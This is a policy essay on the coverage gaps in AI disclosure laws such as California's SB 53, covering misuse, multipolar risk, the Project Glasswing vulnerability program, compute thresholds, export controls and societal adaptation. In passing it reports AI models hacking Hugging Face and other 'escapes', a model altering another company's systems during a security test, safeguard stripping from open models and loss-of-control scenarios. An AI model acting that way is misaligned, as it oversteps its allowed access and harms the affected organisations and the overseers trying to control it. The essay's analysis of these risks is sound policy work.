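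Bostrom estimates that even halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut the risk by only about 5 to 10%. Nobody knows in advance how destructive a new technology will be, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization might be one, ten, a hundred or many thousands. He treats each tenfold step as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, so halving prevents disaster in 10% of cases if the uncertainty covers three steps, and in 5% if it covers six.

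As far as public tests show, today's open-weight models are far less dangerous than the nuclear bomb in this example, but the reasoning still applies to any harm that one attacker can cause alone. A safety framework at Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't constrain someone who runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on rented chips, and that person won't file an incident report. Developers of closed models can report the misuse they catch on their own services, but the most careful attackers have good reason to work elsewhere.

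Well-meaning developers can also cause harm if enough of them are able to. Suppose several developers each have a model whose weights would do more harm than good if published. Each developer independently estimates the value of publishing, with some error. The one that most underestimates the harm may then publish, even if all the others decide against it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem with a formula. If each of N agents has a chance p of wrongly thinking the action is good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

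In their main example, the action's true value is −1 and the agents' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action to be good. With four agents, the chance that at least one takes the action is about 50%. With forty, by the same formula, it is 99.9%.

The first remedy is for the agents to share data and reasoning, and disclosure by even a few developers could help a lot. If all four agents shared their estimates and acted on the average, the chance of a mistake would fall from 50% to about 2%. If there were forty developers and only four had to publish their estimates, the other thirty-six could each average those four with their own. The chance that any of the thirty-six wrongly goes ahead would then fall from 99.8% to about 8%.

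This is a best case because it assumes that the thirty-six developers want to do the right thing and trust a competitor's estimate as much as their own. A company that needs the publicity of an open release may not. It also assumes that the four leaders make independent errors. If they all overlooked the same danger, their reports would spread the mistake.

Disclosure itself can do harm. Bostrom and colleagues mention the hydrogen bomb, whose mechanism only four governments are thought to have known until the late 1970s. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then worked it out and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues argue that people in such situations should generally defer to the group. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, points out that Bostrom's group concedes the historical record doesn't clearly support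 this advice. The case for sharing test results doesn't depend on that advice.

### Many systems and competitive pressure

Disclosure is weakest against harms that no single developer or attacker causes. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes several scenarios in which AI leads to human extinction, for which no single person or machine is responsible. In one, companies automate more and more of their work and trade mostly with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Competition to produce keeps the process going. Critch calls such a process "agent-agnostic" because it doesn't depend much on which agents carry out which parts, so if one company withdraws, another takes its place.

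This may not end in disaster. If each company's AI really served its shareholders, it should at some point stop using resources in ways that harm them. But the story still shows a problem for disclosure, because every company could truthfully report that its model follows instructions and passes its tests, while the danger comes from what the companies do together.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among interacting AI systems into three kinds. Systems with compatible goals can fail to coordinate, systems with opposed goals can end up in conflict, and systems that ought to compete can collude. One case study concerns pricing software at German petrol stations. Two programs could each learn that cutting prices only leads the other to do the same, then keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. Testing either program alone wouldn't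 reveal this. The paper also notes that many surveys of AI risk consider only individual systems. SB 53 likewise requires each developer to disclose information about its own models.

Pressure on individual companies doesn't help much. Bostrom describes a private action that saves each person a small fraction of their income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half of all people. If people became twice as altruistic, so that tempting half of them took a saving of 2%, that would avert disaster only if the action saved between 1% and 2%. Similarly, bad publicity stops a company from cutting corners only when the company gains less from doing so than it loses in reputation.

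Wider coverage would do little to show regulators how different developers' systems affect each other. A law that covered all forty developers in a market would produce forty separate reports, and a regulator would still have to find out how the systems interact.

| Benefit | Loss of control in a leading laboratory | Misuse by the least careful | Many systems and competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Strong, because the developer sees the model first | Strong if defenders can act within months | Weak, since no single model has the dangerous capability |
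| Pressure | Fairly strong, but rivals give a reason for haste | Almost none on people who don't disclose | Weak, since competitors replace a company that slows down |
| Learning from incidents | Strong if the law counts near misses | Partial, since attackers don't report | Weak, since each report concerns one developer |
| Evidence for policy | Strong | Partial, and mostly about closed models | Weak, and possibly misleading |

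### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much it matters where the risk lies. Suppose each holder of a dangerous capability has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and disclosure halves this to 1%. Halving is generous, because there is no good evidence that disclosure has so large an effect. If the holders' chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is one minus the product of each holder's chance of not causing one.

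If each holder independently carries a 2% yearly risk, and disclosure cuts that to 1%, then with four holders, all required to disclose, the total yearly risk falls from 1 − 0.98^4 = 7.8% to 1 − 0.99^4 = 3.9%. With forty holders, only four required to disclose, it falls from 1 − 0.98^40 = 55.4% to 1 − (0.99^4 × 0.98^36) = 53.6%. The four companies improve by the same amount in both cases, but the total hardly changes in the second because the other thirty-six holders are as risky as before.

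Disclosure can still help when there are many holders, if a few of them carry most of the risk. Suppose instead that the four leaders carry a 10% risk each, because only they have the most capable models, and that the other thirty-six carry 0.2% each. Halving the leaders' risk now cuts the total from about 39% to 24%.

| Who holds the risk | Who discloses | Yearly risk without disclosure | Yearly risk with disclosure |
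|---|---|---|---|
| 4 holders at 2% each | All 4 | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| 40 holders at 2% each | 4 | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| 40 holders at 2% each | All 40 | 55.4% | 33.1% |
| 4 leaders at 10%, 36 others at 0.2% | The 4 leaders | 39.0% | 24.2% |

The number of holders matters less than the leaders' share of the combined risk. If each of the forty holders carries a 2% risk, the four leaders account for a tenth of the sum of the individual risks, but if each leader carries 10% and each of the others 0.2%, the leaders' share rises to 85%. Someone who mainly fears loss of control at the frontier therefore has less reason to worry about the coverage gaps than someone who mainly fears misuse.

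The assumption that holders' risks are independent is doubtful. Many of the forty might be running copies of the same weights, with the same flaws. Shared flaws would lower the total risk. In the extreme case, all forty would fail in exactly the same circumstances, and the total would be 2% instead of 55%. Shared flaws would also make partial coverage even less useful. If disclosure made only the four leaders safer, the total would still be 2%, because the other thirty-six would fail as before.

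The holders may also all be unsure how dangerous the technology is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody can cause a catastrophe with it and a 10% chance that it is easy to misuse, which would give each holder a 20% yearly chance of causing one. The average risk per holder is still 2%. With four holders, the total risk falls from 5.9% to 3.4% if all of them disclose. With forty, the total is 10.0% whether or not the four leaders disclose, and 9.9% if all forty do. If the technology is easy to misuse, at least one of the forty will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if they all become twice as careful. This is close to Bostrom's reasoning about halving the number of attackers.

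### What a few months' warning is worth

The best reason to keep disclosure rules for a few leading developers, which the calculation so far leaves out, is that their reports describe what others will soon have. Open-weight models have recently followed the leading closed models by roughly three to seven months, so a report on a leading model's new hacking ability is also a forecast of what anyone will be able to download later in the year. Defenders can use those months to fix software, even if the later users never disclose anything.

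In the example with forty holders at 2% each, suppose the leaders' warnings let defenders cut the risk from each of the other thirty-six by a quarter, to 1.5%. The total then falls to 44.2%, compared with 53.6% if disclosure affects only the leaders. Even a much smaller effect would be valuable, because cutting each of the thirty-six risks by about 5.5%, from 2% to 1.89%, reduces the total as much as halving the risk at all four leaders.

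Bostrom also notes that a dangerous technology may be so hard to use that only a few specialists can manage it for the first several years. Society can use that time to introduce more lasting protection before the technology spreads, though with AI the delay is months instead of years.

A warning works only if the leading developers get the capability first, notice it and disclose it, and defenders then finish their work before others catch up. Transparency laws can help with disclosure, but they don't give defenders more staff or time.

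### What defenders did after April 2026

The clearest test so far began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave about 50 organizations access to the model through a program called Project Glasswing instead of selling it. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within six to twelve months. Defenders had almost exactly seven months between the April announcement and November 4, when Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that roughly matched the later Mythos 5 at hacking, became downloadable.

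The best-resourced organizations used the time well. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them as serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release, which took more than 100 developers about two months, according to pancake's *Myths in R2Land* (2026). The fixes came out on April 21, so Mozilla had done most of the work before the public announcement and benefited more from early access to AI tools than from the public warning.

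Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, have been much slower. In May, Coopersmith (2026) passed on Anthropic's first public totals to a security mailing list, in a message titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The dashboard's latest figures (Anthropic, 2026) are for November 2, two days before K3.1 Pro's weights became public.

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
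|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Number of projects affected by the reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a fix | 6% | 12% |

About 4,460 reported flaws therefore had no known fix when a comparable hacking model became available to everyone. Some of them may not be real, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. But a fix protects only people who install it, and attackers can cheaply turn some published fixes into attacks on people who haven't.

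VulnCheck, a security company that tracks the program, reports an even lower count of 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), only 15 more than in early September. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), the counts differ because VulnCheck used the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list, while Anthropic's total of 629 includes every flaw for which it knows of a fix. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain the harsh tone. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, but still only an eighth of the flaws reported.

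Flaws can be fixed only as fast as people can check and repair them. Anthropic found in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. By October its own reviewers couldn't keep up either, and had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic then began offering scans directly to projects that would check the results themselves.

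The results of those scans have varied. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had analyzed 34 by early November. He found that 19 weren't security flaws and that six were minor. By contrast, the maintainer of radare2, a program for analyzing software, received 372 reports in one night and spotted no false positives. But even accurate reports can arrive faster than one person can act on them. The maintainer, who calls himself pancake, runs the project alone as a hobby, and its policy is to fix known flaws within 24 hours.

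Large businesses also responded to the announcement. *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) reports that company boards began paying attention to the subject, although progress was very uneven. An executive at the consulting firm Accenture said that about 80% of his clients' early effort went into installing fixes faster, but that by October about 80% went into rethinking how they decide which weaknesses matter. Consultants who sell this work have a reason to describe it favorably, but this is the kind of change one would hope for after a useful warning.

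Some experts think the warning was overstated. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models and criticizes Anthropic for asking the public to trust it. CAISI's Chrome test doesn't support the first point, at least for attacks, because Mythos Preview clearly outperformed the generally available models it was compared with. Schneier's criticism about trust is more persuasive, because in April few outsiders could check what Anthropic had found.

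VulnCheck adds that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. The flaws may not have been very useful, maintainers may have fixed the useful ones in time, or attacks may have gone unnoticed. In June, VulnCheck warned that attackers might find some of the unreported flaws before Anthropic got to them.

One company's announcement also changed government policy within about two months. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered, for the first time under this administration, a government review of the most capable models before release. The order it issued in June made participation voluntary. CAISI also agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The company made its disclosure in an announcement, not in a report under SB 53.

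On this evidence, early warning helped, but seven months was too short for many open-source projects. The program also went well beyond disclosure. Anthropic gave defenders a powerful model, paid outside firms to check the results and wrote to maintainers about particular flaws, none of which SB 53 requires. If the company had only published a summary of its risk assessment, defenders would have known that better hacking tools were coming, but not which code to fix.

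Seven months' warning may be worth even less against other dangers, such as a biological attack, unless governments have prepared in advance. A browser maker can send a fix to millions of computers in days. If a leading developer reports that its model can help someone make a pathogen, health agencies can improve their monitoring and order supplies, but developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer.

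### Could disclosure make things worse?

One objection is that disclosure rules burden only careful companies. The direct cost to a large developer is small, but the attention that disclosure brings may do more harm. A company that tests thoroughly for dangerous capabilities and publishes what it finds may attract critics and investigators, while a competitor that runs no biological tests has nothing alarming to publish. Disclosure rules could therefore discourage testing.

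The aftermath of the Hugging Face hack suggests that the effect isn't always so bad. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen a law it once opposed. When one company discloses a problem, its competitors may find it easier to admit they have the same problem. But all three are large American companies with reputations to protect, so this is poor evidence about how an anonymous developer of a modified model would behave.

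Disclosure also informs rivals and attackers. Once a company reveals, even in a redacted report, that its model can find thousands of flaws, every other laboratory knows it can be done. Bostrom describes a similar dilemma in his story about nuclear weapons that are easy to make. The physicist who discovers the method wants his colleagues to stop publishing, but he can't persuade them without explaining why, and the explanation spreads the idea.

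For more detailed information, delaying publication can remove much of the harm. The software industry usually waits 90 days before publishing a new flaw, or about 45 days after a fix comes out. Anthropic also publishes a "hash" of each flaw it has reported or plans to report. The hash is a short code calculated from the flaw's full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but changing even one word of the description would produce a different hash. When the company later publishes the description, anyone can check that it matches. Developers could do the same with sensitive test results in a safety report. A matching hash would prove only that the text hadn't changed since the hash was published, so someone independent would still have to check whether the results were right.

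False assurance is harder to avoid, and it becomes a more serious problem as capability spreads. Governor Newsom raised this concern when he vetoed SB 1047. If forty developers each had one serious incident and only the four covered ones reported theirs, legislators would read about four of the forty incidents in California's yearly summary. A summary with no incidents might mean that the leading companies had become safer, or that the incidents were happening at developers the law doesn't cover.

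Accurate figures can mislead in the same way. According to Anthropic, outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966. The confirmed total also includes flaws that someone had already reported or that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The dashboard explains all of this and recommends the number of fixes as a more reliable measure, but a hurried reader could still take the percentage to mean that nearly all the findings were real.

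## Which changes would close the gaps, and what would they cost?

No single reform closes all the coverage gaps. Legislators could bring small laboratories and companies that modify other people's models under the law fairly cheaply. They have much less power over a foreign developer that only gives its weights away, so governments would have to test such models themselves or persuade other governments to regulate them. No one can take back weights that people have already downloaded, so some researchers put more effort into preparing society for their use.

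### Thresholds that move

California's yearly review of its definitions, due to begin by January 1, 2027, is the most obvious chance to change the thresholds. The Department of Technology must consider, among other things, whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply, how simple the definitions are, and what academics, companies and open-source developers think. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that choosing which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

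The review is unlikely to close the gaps by itself. SB 53 calls for definitions that fit models and developers at the frontier, so the department could recommend covering a model like Kimi K3, which was close to the frontier in ability, but a weaker model with one dangerous skill would be outside the review's scope. Even if legislators adopted a recommendation in 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028.

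The required review also leaves out the definition of a critical safety incident, and that definition is why OpenAI didn't have to report that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), the June draft that preceded their FRONTIER Act, offered a simple remedy. Its definition included any loss of control of a frontier model and any failure of its risk-mitigation measures, even if nobody was hurt.

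A threshold that rises with the largest training runs would widen the gaps. Suppose a law covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute. If that run used 2.5 × 10^27 operations in mid-2026, the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^26, and K3 would be further below it than it is below the threshold now. Lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient would narrow the gaps. A threshold of 10^26 in 2025 that fell 2.5-fold a year would reach 1.6 × 10^25 in 2027, which might be low enough to cover K3.

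Most official and expert proposals, however, would raise thresholds or let officials raise them. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise thresholds but not lower them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise the EU's systemic-risk threshold to 10^26. That would spare many developers paperwork, but the EU would no longer presume that K3 or Cursor's Composer 2.5 poses a systemic risk.

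A law could also define the frontier by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo would both qualify by Raschka's figures. A student's slightly altered copy of K3.1 Pro would qualify too, so the law would also need a minimum size for the modification or a much lighter duty for small changes. A developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would be covered.

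Brundage and colleagues want to use the definition for independent audits, in which outside experts examine a company's confidential records and models. They argue that disclosure alone can't justify trust, because companies have good reasons to keep many safety details secret and outsiders can reasonably doubt a company's checks on its own work. They recommend a basic audit for frontier AI generally and a deeper one for the companies closest to the state of the art. Even the basic audit matches the best current practice, so a start-up might find it expensive.

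### Duties triggered by a test

A law could impose duties when a model shows a dangerous skill, rather than when it reaches a certain size. The White House's voluntary review already works roughly this way. It asks developers of closed American models to submit them for testing before release if benchmarks show state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). Ramkumar's sources expected confusion about which models count as state of the art and thought SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. The order behind the review does not let officials approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

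"State of the art" is also the wrong test for a law about danger. A model that matches the best hacking model of six months ago is no longer state of the art, but an attacker can use it to break into the same networks. A fixed capability threshold would make more sense, such as completing AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network at least once in ten tries. K3 met that standard in July, so the law would have covered it regardless of its compute or its developer's revenue and nationality.

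The right level also depends on what people can already get. A Just Security essay against blanket bans on software exports argues that releasing another open model may add little risk when comparable ones exist. A model that enables something new, such as the design of a biological weapon, could add a lot. The added risk also depends on the attacker, since a government may have strong closed models of its own while a small group relies on open ones.

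In principle, a capability trigger could cover small laboratories, derivative models and foreign developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the main objection, that it would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous skills in their models. A law could avoid this by requiring a government laboratory to test every new model above a low compute threshold, say 10^25 operations. Taxpayers would pay for the tests instead of small developers, and the government would need enough testers to avoid delaying harmless releases.

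### A short notice from small developers

A developer that can't afford a full safety framework could still fill in a short notice that names the base model, outlines the added training, lists any tests for dangerous skills and gives a contact for reporting problems. A rule requiring this notice would have made Cursor name Kimi K2.5 on the day it announced Composer 2, before a customer found out. If the notice took 20 hours at $100 an hour, it would cost $2,000, a thousandth of the $2 million assumed earlier for full compliance.

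Even short notices become a burden if many people have to write them. If people upload 100,000 modified models a year and each notice takes two hours, they would spend 200,000 hours a year on paperwork, nearly all of it about harmless models. Legislators could limit the requirement to modified versions of models that had already shown a dangerous skill in testing. Someone who taught a small model better French would then file nothing, while a company that trained K3.1 Pro on hacking material would have to describe what it had done.

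The idea fits Slater's principle that each party should disclose what it knows, and it addresses Newsom's complaint about ignoring small but dangerous models. In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan's June draft exempted companies with revenue of $50 million or less, even if they had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Their July bill dropped that exemption but would still leave out small laboratories and modifiers below the compute threshold.

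Careless and malicious developers are the least likely to file reports, especially if they can upload anonymously, so the duty would mostly produce information about companies that want to stay in business. Those include many of the developers who build useful products on open weights, and their reports could reveal faults in the base model that its original developer never sees.

### Cloud companies and hosting sites

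People who modify or run a large model usually have to rent chips, and people who share one usually use a hosting site. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) points out that American law can cover these services even when it can't cover the developer. Some defenders of open models also like this approach. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues that firms that provide access to models are often best placed to act against misuse.

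Under a know-your-customer rule, modeled on banking rules, a cloud company would check who its large customers are, who owns them and why they want the computing power. Ansari thinks companies could start soon, since they already record chips, hours and power use for billing. In one set of tests, software distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. A customer can also split a job between several providers so that none sees the total.

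The customers who matter may also be very small. President Biden's order on AI set a reporting threshold for computing clusters at 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at full speed. K3.1 Pro can run on about 16 of these chips. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of specialist text would take 6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × 10^9 ≈ 6 × 10^20 operations in total, or about 430 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost less than $900. A rule that covered such customers would apply to almost anyone who rents a few servers.

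Hosting sites have an easier task. They could display any government test results, remove versions that testers found especially dangerous, and make uploaders name the base model. This would mainly help ordinary businesses avoid bad models, since a determined attacker could still get a removed version from someone who had already downloaded it.

Requiring cloud companies to inspect what customers do would reduce users' privacy. Many businesses choose open-weight models so that no other company sees their data, and they would lose part of that benefit. Checking customers' identities is much less intrusive than reading their requests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can afford these checks more easily than a small cloud company can, and all three also develop their own models, so strict rules could give them an advantage over competitors.

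### Government tests for models from anywhere

CAISI can already test any open-weight model without asking the developer, as it did with DeepSeek's. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have made testing foreign competitors' systems one of CAISI's legal duties. Congress could go a little further and require CAISI to test every widely used model within weeks of release and publish the results. CAISI could identify these models from download counts and traffic at cloud companies.

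MacCarthy would go much further, making safety review a condition of selling or distributing any AI model in the United States, open or closed, foreign or domestic, and banning models that fail. One of his examples is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered another company's systems during a security test after the testing firm left it connected to the internet by mistake. Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt the newer model from testing.

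MacCarthy's argument is convincing for accidents, because a model that misbehaves by itself endangers ordinary companies that use it as released. It is weaker for misuse. Critics object that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards through fine-tuning or get around them by distillation. But the developer of a closed model can watch for abuse and cut off a customer. A useful test of an open-weight model should therefore also measure what it can do after someone has removed its safeguards.

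A ban would be much harder to justify and enforce than a requirement to publish test results. MacCarthy compares it with gun laws, which reduce harm even though some criminals still get guns. He also argues that people would need a hosting site or a large cloud company to use a banned model. But they can pass files to each other and rent chips abroad, and home computers can run the smaller models. Honest researchers, including those who study how to make open models safer, would be the first to lose access. A ban might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system.

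Testing models and publishing the results has fewer drawbacks and would provide information about all three kinds of omitted developer. It would reveal nothing about unreleased models, though. Its other main limit is that a government can test a foreign open-weight model only after release, when attackers have it too, unless the developer shares it early.

### Export controls

Export controls are meant to slow foreign developers down, not to make them disclose anything. The United States first restricted chips and then, with help from the Netherlands and Japan, the machines that make them. According to the American Action Forum, the controls have since spread to cloud computing, which lets foreign companies use advanced chips without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the latest rule, discussed in *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026), has since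 November 19 required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

The government has also tried to control a model directly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to a model instead of chips. Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) attributes the reversal to comparable capabilities being available elsewhere. That explanation is overstated for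 hacking, where GLM-5.2 was well behind the best American models, but many ordinary customers could switch to other models.

Controls on weights work even less well once a developer has published them. The Biden administration's short-lived rule on exporting model weights exempted published ones. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control at publication, but argues that export controls can still work at "the right chokepoints". Computing power is the most promising one, because a foreign laboratory needs chips to train its next model even if nobody can withdraw its last one. Very few companies make the most advanced chips and their memory, so governments can monitor production more easily than downloads.

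The new rule could lengthen the capability lag. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all remote access to advanced chips. Going from six months between releases to twelve would add about three months to the average lag, if each new model were still as close to the leaders at release as before. The effect would be smaller if DeepSeek or Z.ai released a comparable model in the meantime.

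Three more months would help the open-source maintainers who are still fixing the flaws that Anthropic's models found. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that earlier export controls limited Chinese companies' computing power without stopping DeepSeek from releasing strong, cheap models. A Just Security essay on technological competition concludes that the controls can gain time but no longer determine who leads in AI. Export controls also do nothing about small American laboratories or people who modify models, and they provide no information about how dangerous any model is.

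Export controls can also interfere with safety research. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger. For example, if the results of a test for dangerous biological knowledge count as controlled technology, a company may need a license before a foreign colleague can see them. Any law that requires more biological testing would need an exemption for this work. Chip controls also reduce American companies' sales and give Chinese buyers another reason to develop replacements.

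### Antitrust protection in exchange for open weights

Another way to reduce dependence on Chinese models is to offer developers a better American alternative. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a bargain with the leading American laboratories. They would get the antitrust safe harbor they want, which would let them legally cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. In return, each laboratory that used it would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent experts had evaluated the risks.

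Each scheduled model would therefore come with an outside evaluation, which SB 53 doesn't require. Businesses could also plan around scheduled releases, unlike today's American open releases, which the Manhattan Institute describes as voluntary and one-off. Competition between the companies hosting the models would keep prices close to the cost of computing. Universities and start-ups would benefit most, because they could study and adapt strong models without asking permission.

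The difficulty is deciding how strong the released models should be. Releasing models weaker than K3.1 Pro would add little danger, but developers would have little reason to switch to them. Releasing stronger ones would spread new capabilities. The laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, so they might refuse the bargain. Cooperation between a few dominant companies could also turn into an agreement not to compete, unless the safe harbor was limited to security. Chinese developers would still disclose nothing, and people could modify the American models just as freely.

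### International agreement

A Chinese developer with no business abroad would have to follow American or European disclosure rules only if its own government enforced them. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, the agreement would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the disclosure part could apply to nearly all the leading developers. Britain hasn't settled the details, and compliance would be voluntary unless countries backed the compact with national laws.

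China might accept some controls. Webster points out that in a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for more open-source AI but also for AI to remain secure and controllable. MacCarthy thinks narrow, technical cooperation on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control is feasible. He argues that Washington loses leverage by exempting open models from review, because China then gains nothing by cooperating.

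An agreement to disclose would be easier to check than one to limit training. If a laboratory publishes weights with a safety report, anyone with enough chips can repeat the tests. Checking a limit on training would require inspectors to find every place where a forbidden run could happen. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide that job into watching known facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

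Satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. By the earlier estimate, 5,000 H100s would take about two months to train a model with 10^25 operations, roughly K3's scale, so inspectors looking only for very large buildings could miss such a run. Chips that reliably measure their own use could help inspectors, but Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to put enough of them in place.

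### Preparing for capability that nobody can confine

All the proposals so far would change what developers build, what they disclose or who gets access. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) instead takes as given which capabilities exist and how they spread, and examines how the rest of society can change to reduce the harm. Controls on models become less practical as AI gets cheaper to develop, and they restrict good uses along with bad ones. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a necessary complement to those controls.

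Some measures prevent harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. Against hacking, for example, the police can deter attackers, software maintainers can fix flaws, and hospitals can keep backups so that they can still treat patients after an attack. None of these measures depends on knowing who trained the attacker's model, so they work equally well against a Chinese model, a stranger's modified copy and a model stolen from a company that complied with every law.

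Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected part of managing AI risk. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want other defenses in addition to limiting the models' spread and training them to behave well. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the California study that argued for transparency. The three were announcing a nonprofit to work on resilience, so they have an interest in calling it neglected, but the record on software fixes supports their claim.

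Between May 22 and November 2, the number of known fixes for flaws reported through Anthropic's program rose by 532, or about three a day. At that rate, fixing the roughly 4,460 reported flaws without a known fix would take almost four years, even if no new reports arrived. Fixing them in seven months would require about 6.5 times as many fixes per day. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft included support for the maintainers of critical open-source software. That support would reduce the backlog more than another safety framework would.

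Biological defense can rely on screening DNA orders, which works whichever AI model the customer used. Someone who wants to make a pathogen from a digital sequence usually has to order DNA from a manufacturer, which can compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. But a customer may split an order between companies or choose one that doesn't screen. A model that redesigns proteins might also suggest a sequence that has the same effect but looks unlike anything on the list. Governments could require all manufacturers to screen orders and keep updating the tests, though legitimate laboratories would face some delays and lose some privacy.

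Wider reform is slower. Kapoor and colleagues argue that organizations change more slowly than AI does, so they want to find out which steps cause delay and whether institutions could safely shorten them. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. The same delay would hold up a vaccine in an outbreak.

Adaptation still depends on developers sharing information that is more specific than most of what SB 53 makes public. Maintainers need to know where each flaw is, and companies that screen DNA need to know which methods of disguising a sequence a model can suggest. Developers should tell both groups privately, before release if possible. Health agencies need to know which steps towards a weapon a model makes easier, so they can decide what to stockpile or monitor. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) recommends working out the chain of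 events that could lead to a shock before measuring how well a society could cope. Often only the developer has tested the first steps in that chain.

Governments also need early evidence of how quickly the danger may grow. Kapoor and colleagues want to measure whether AI can automate AI research itself. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. Leading laboratories can see how well their best unreleased models do AI research and how much of that research they already delegate to those models. Disclosure by a few large companies would therefore remain useful even if everyone else had a model only six months older.

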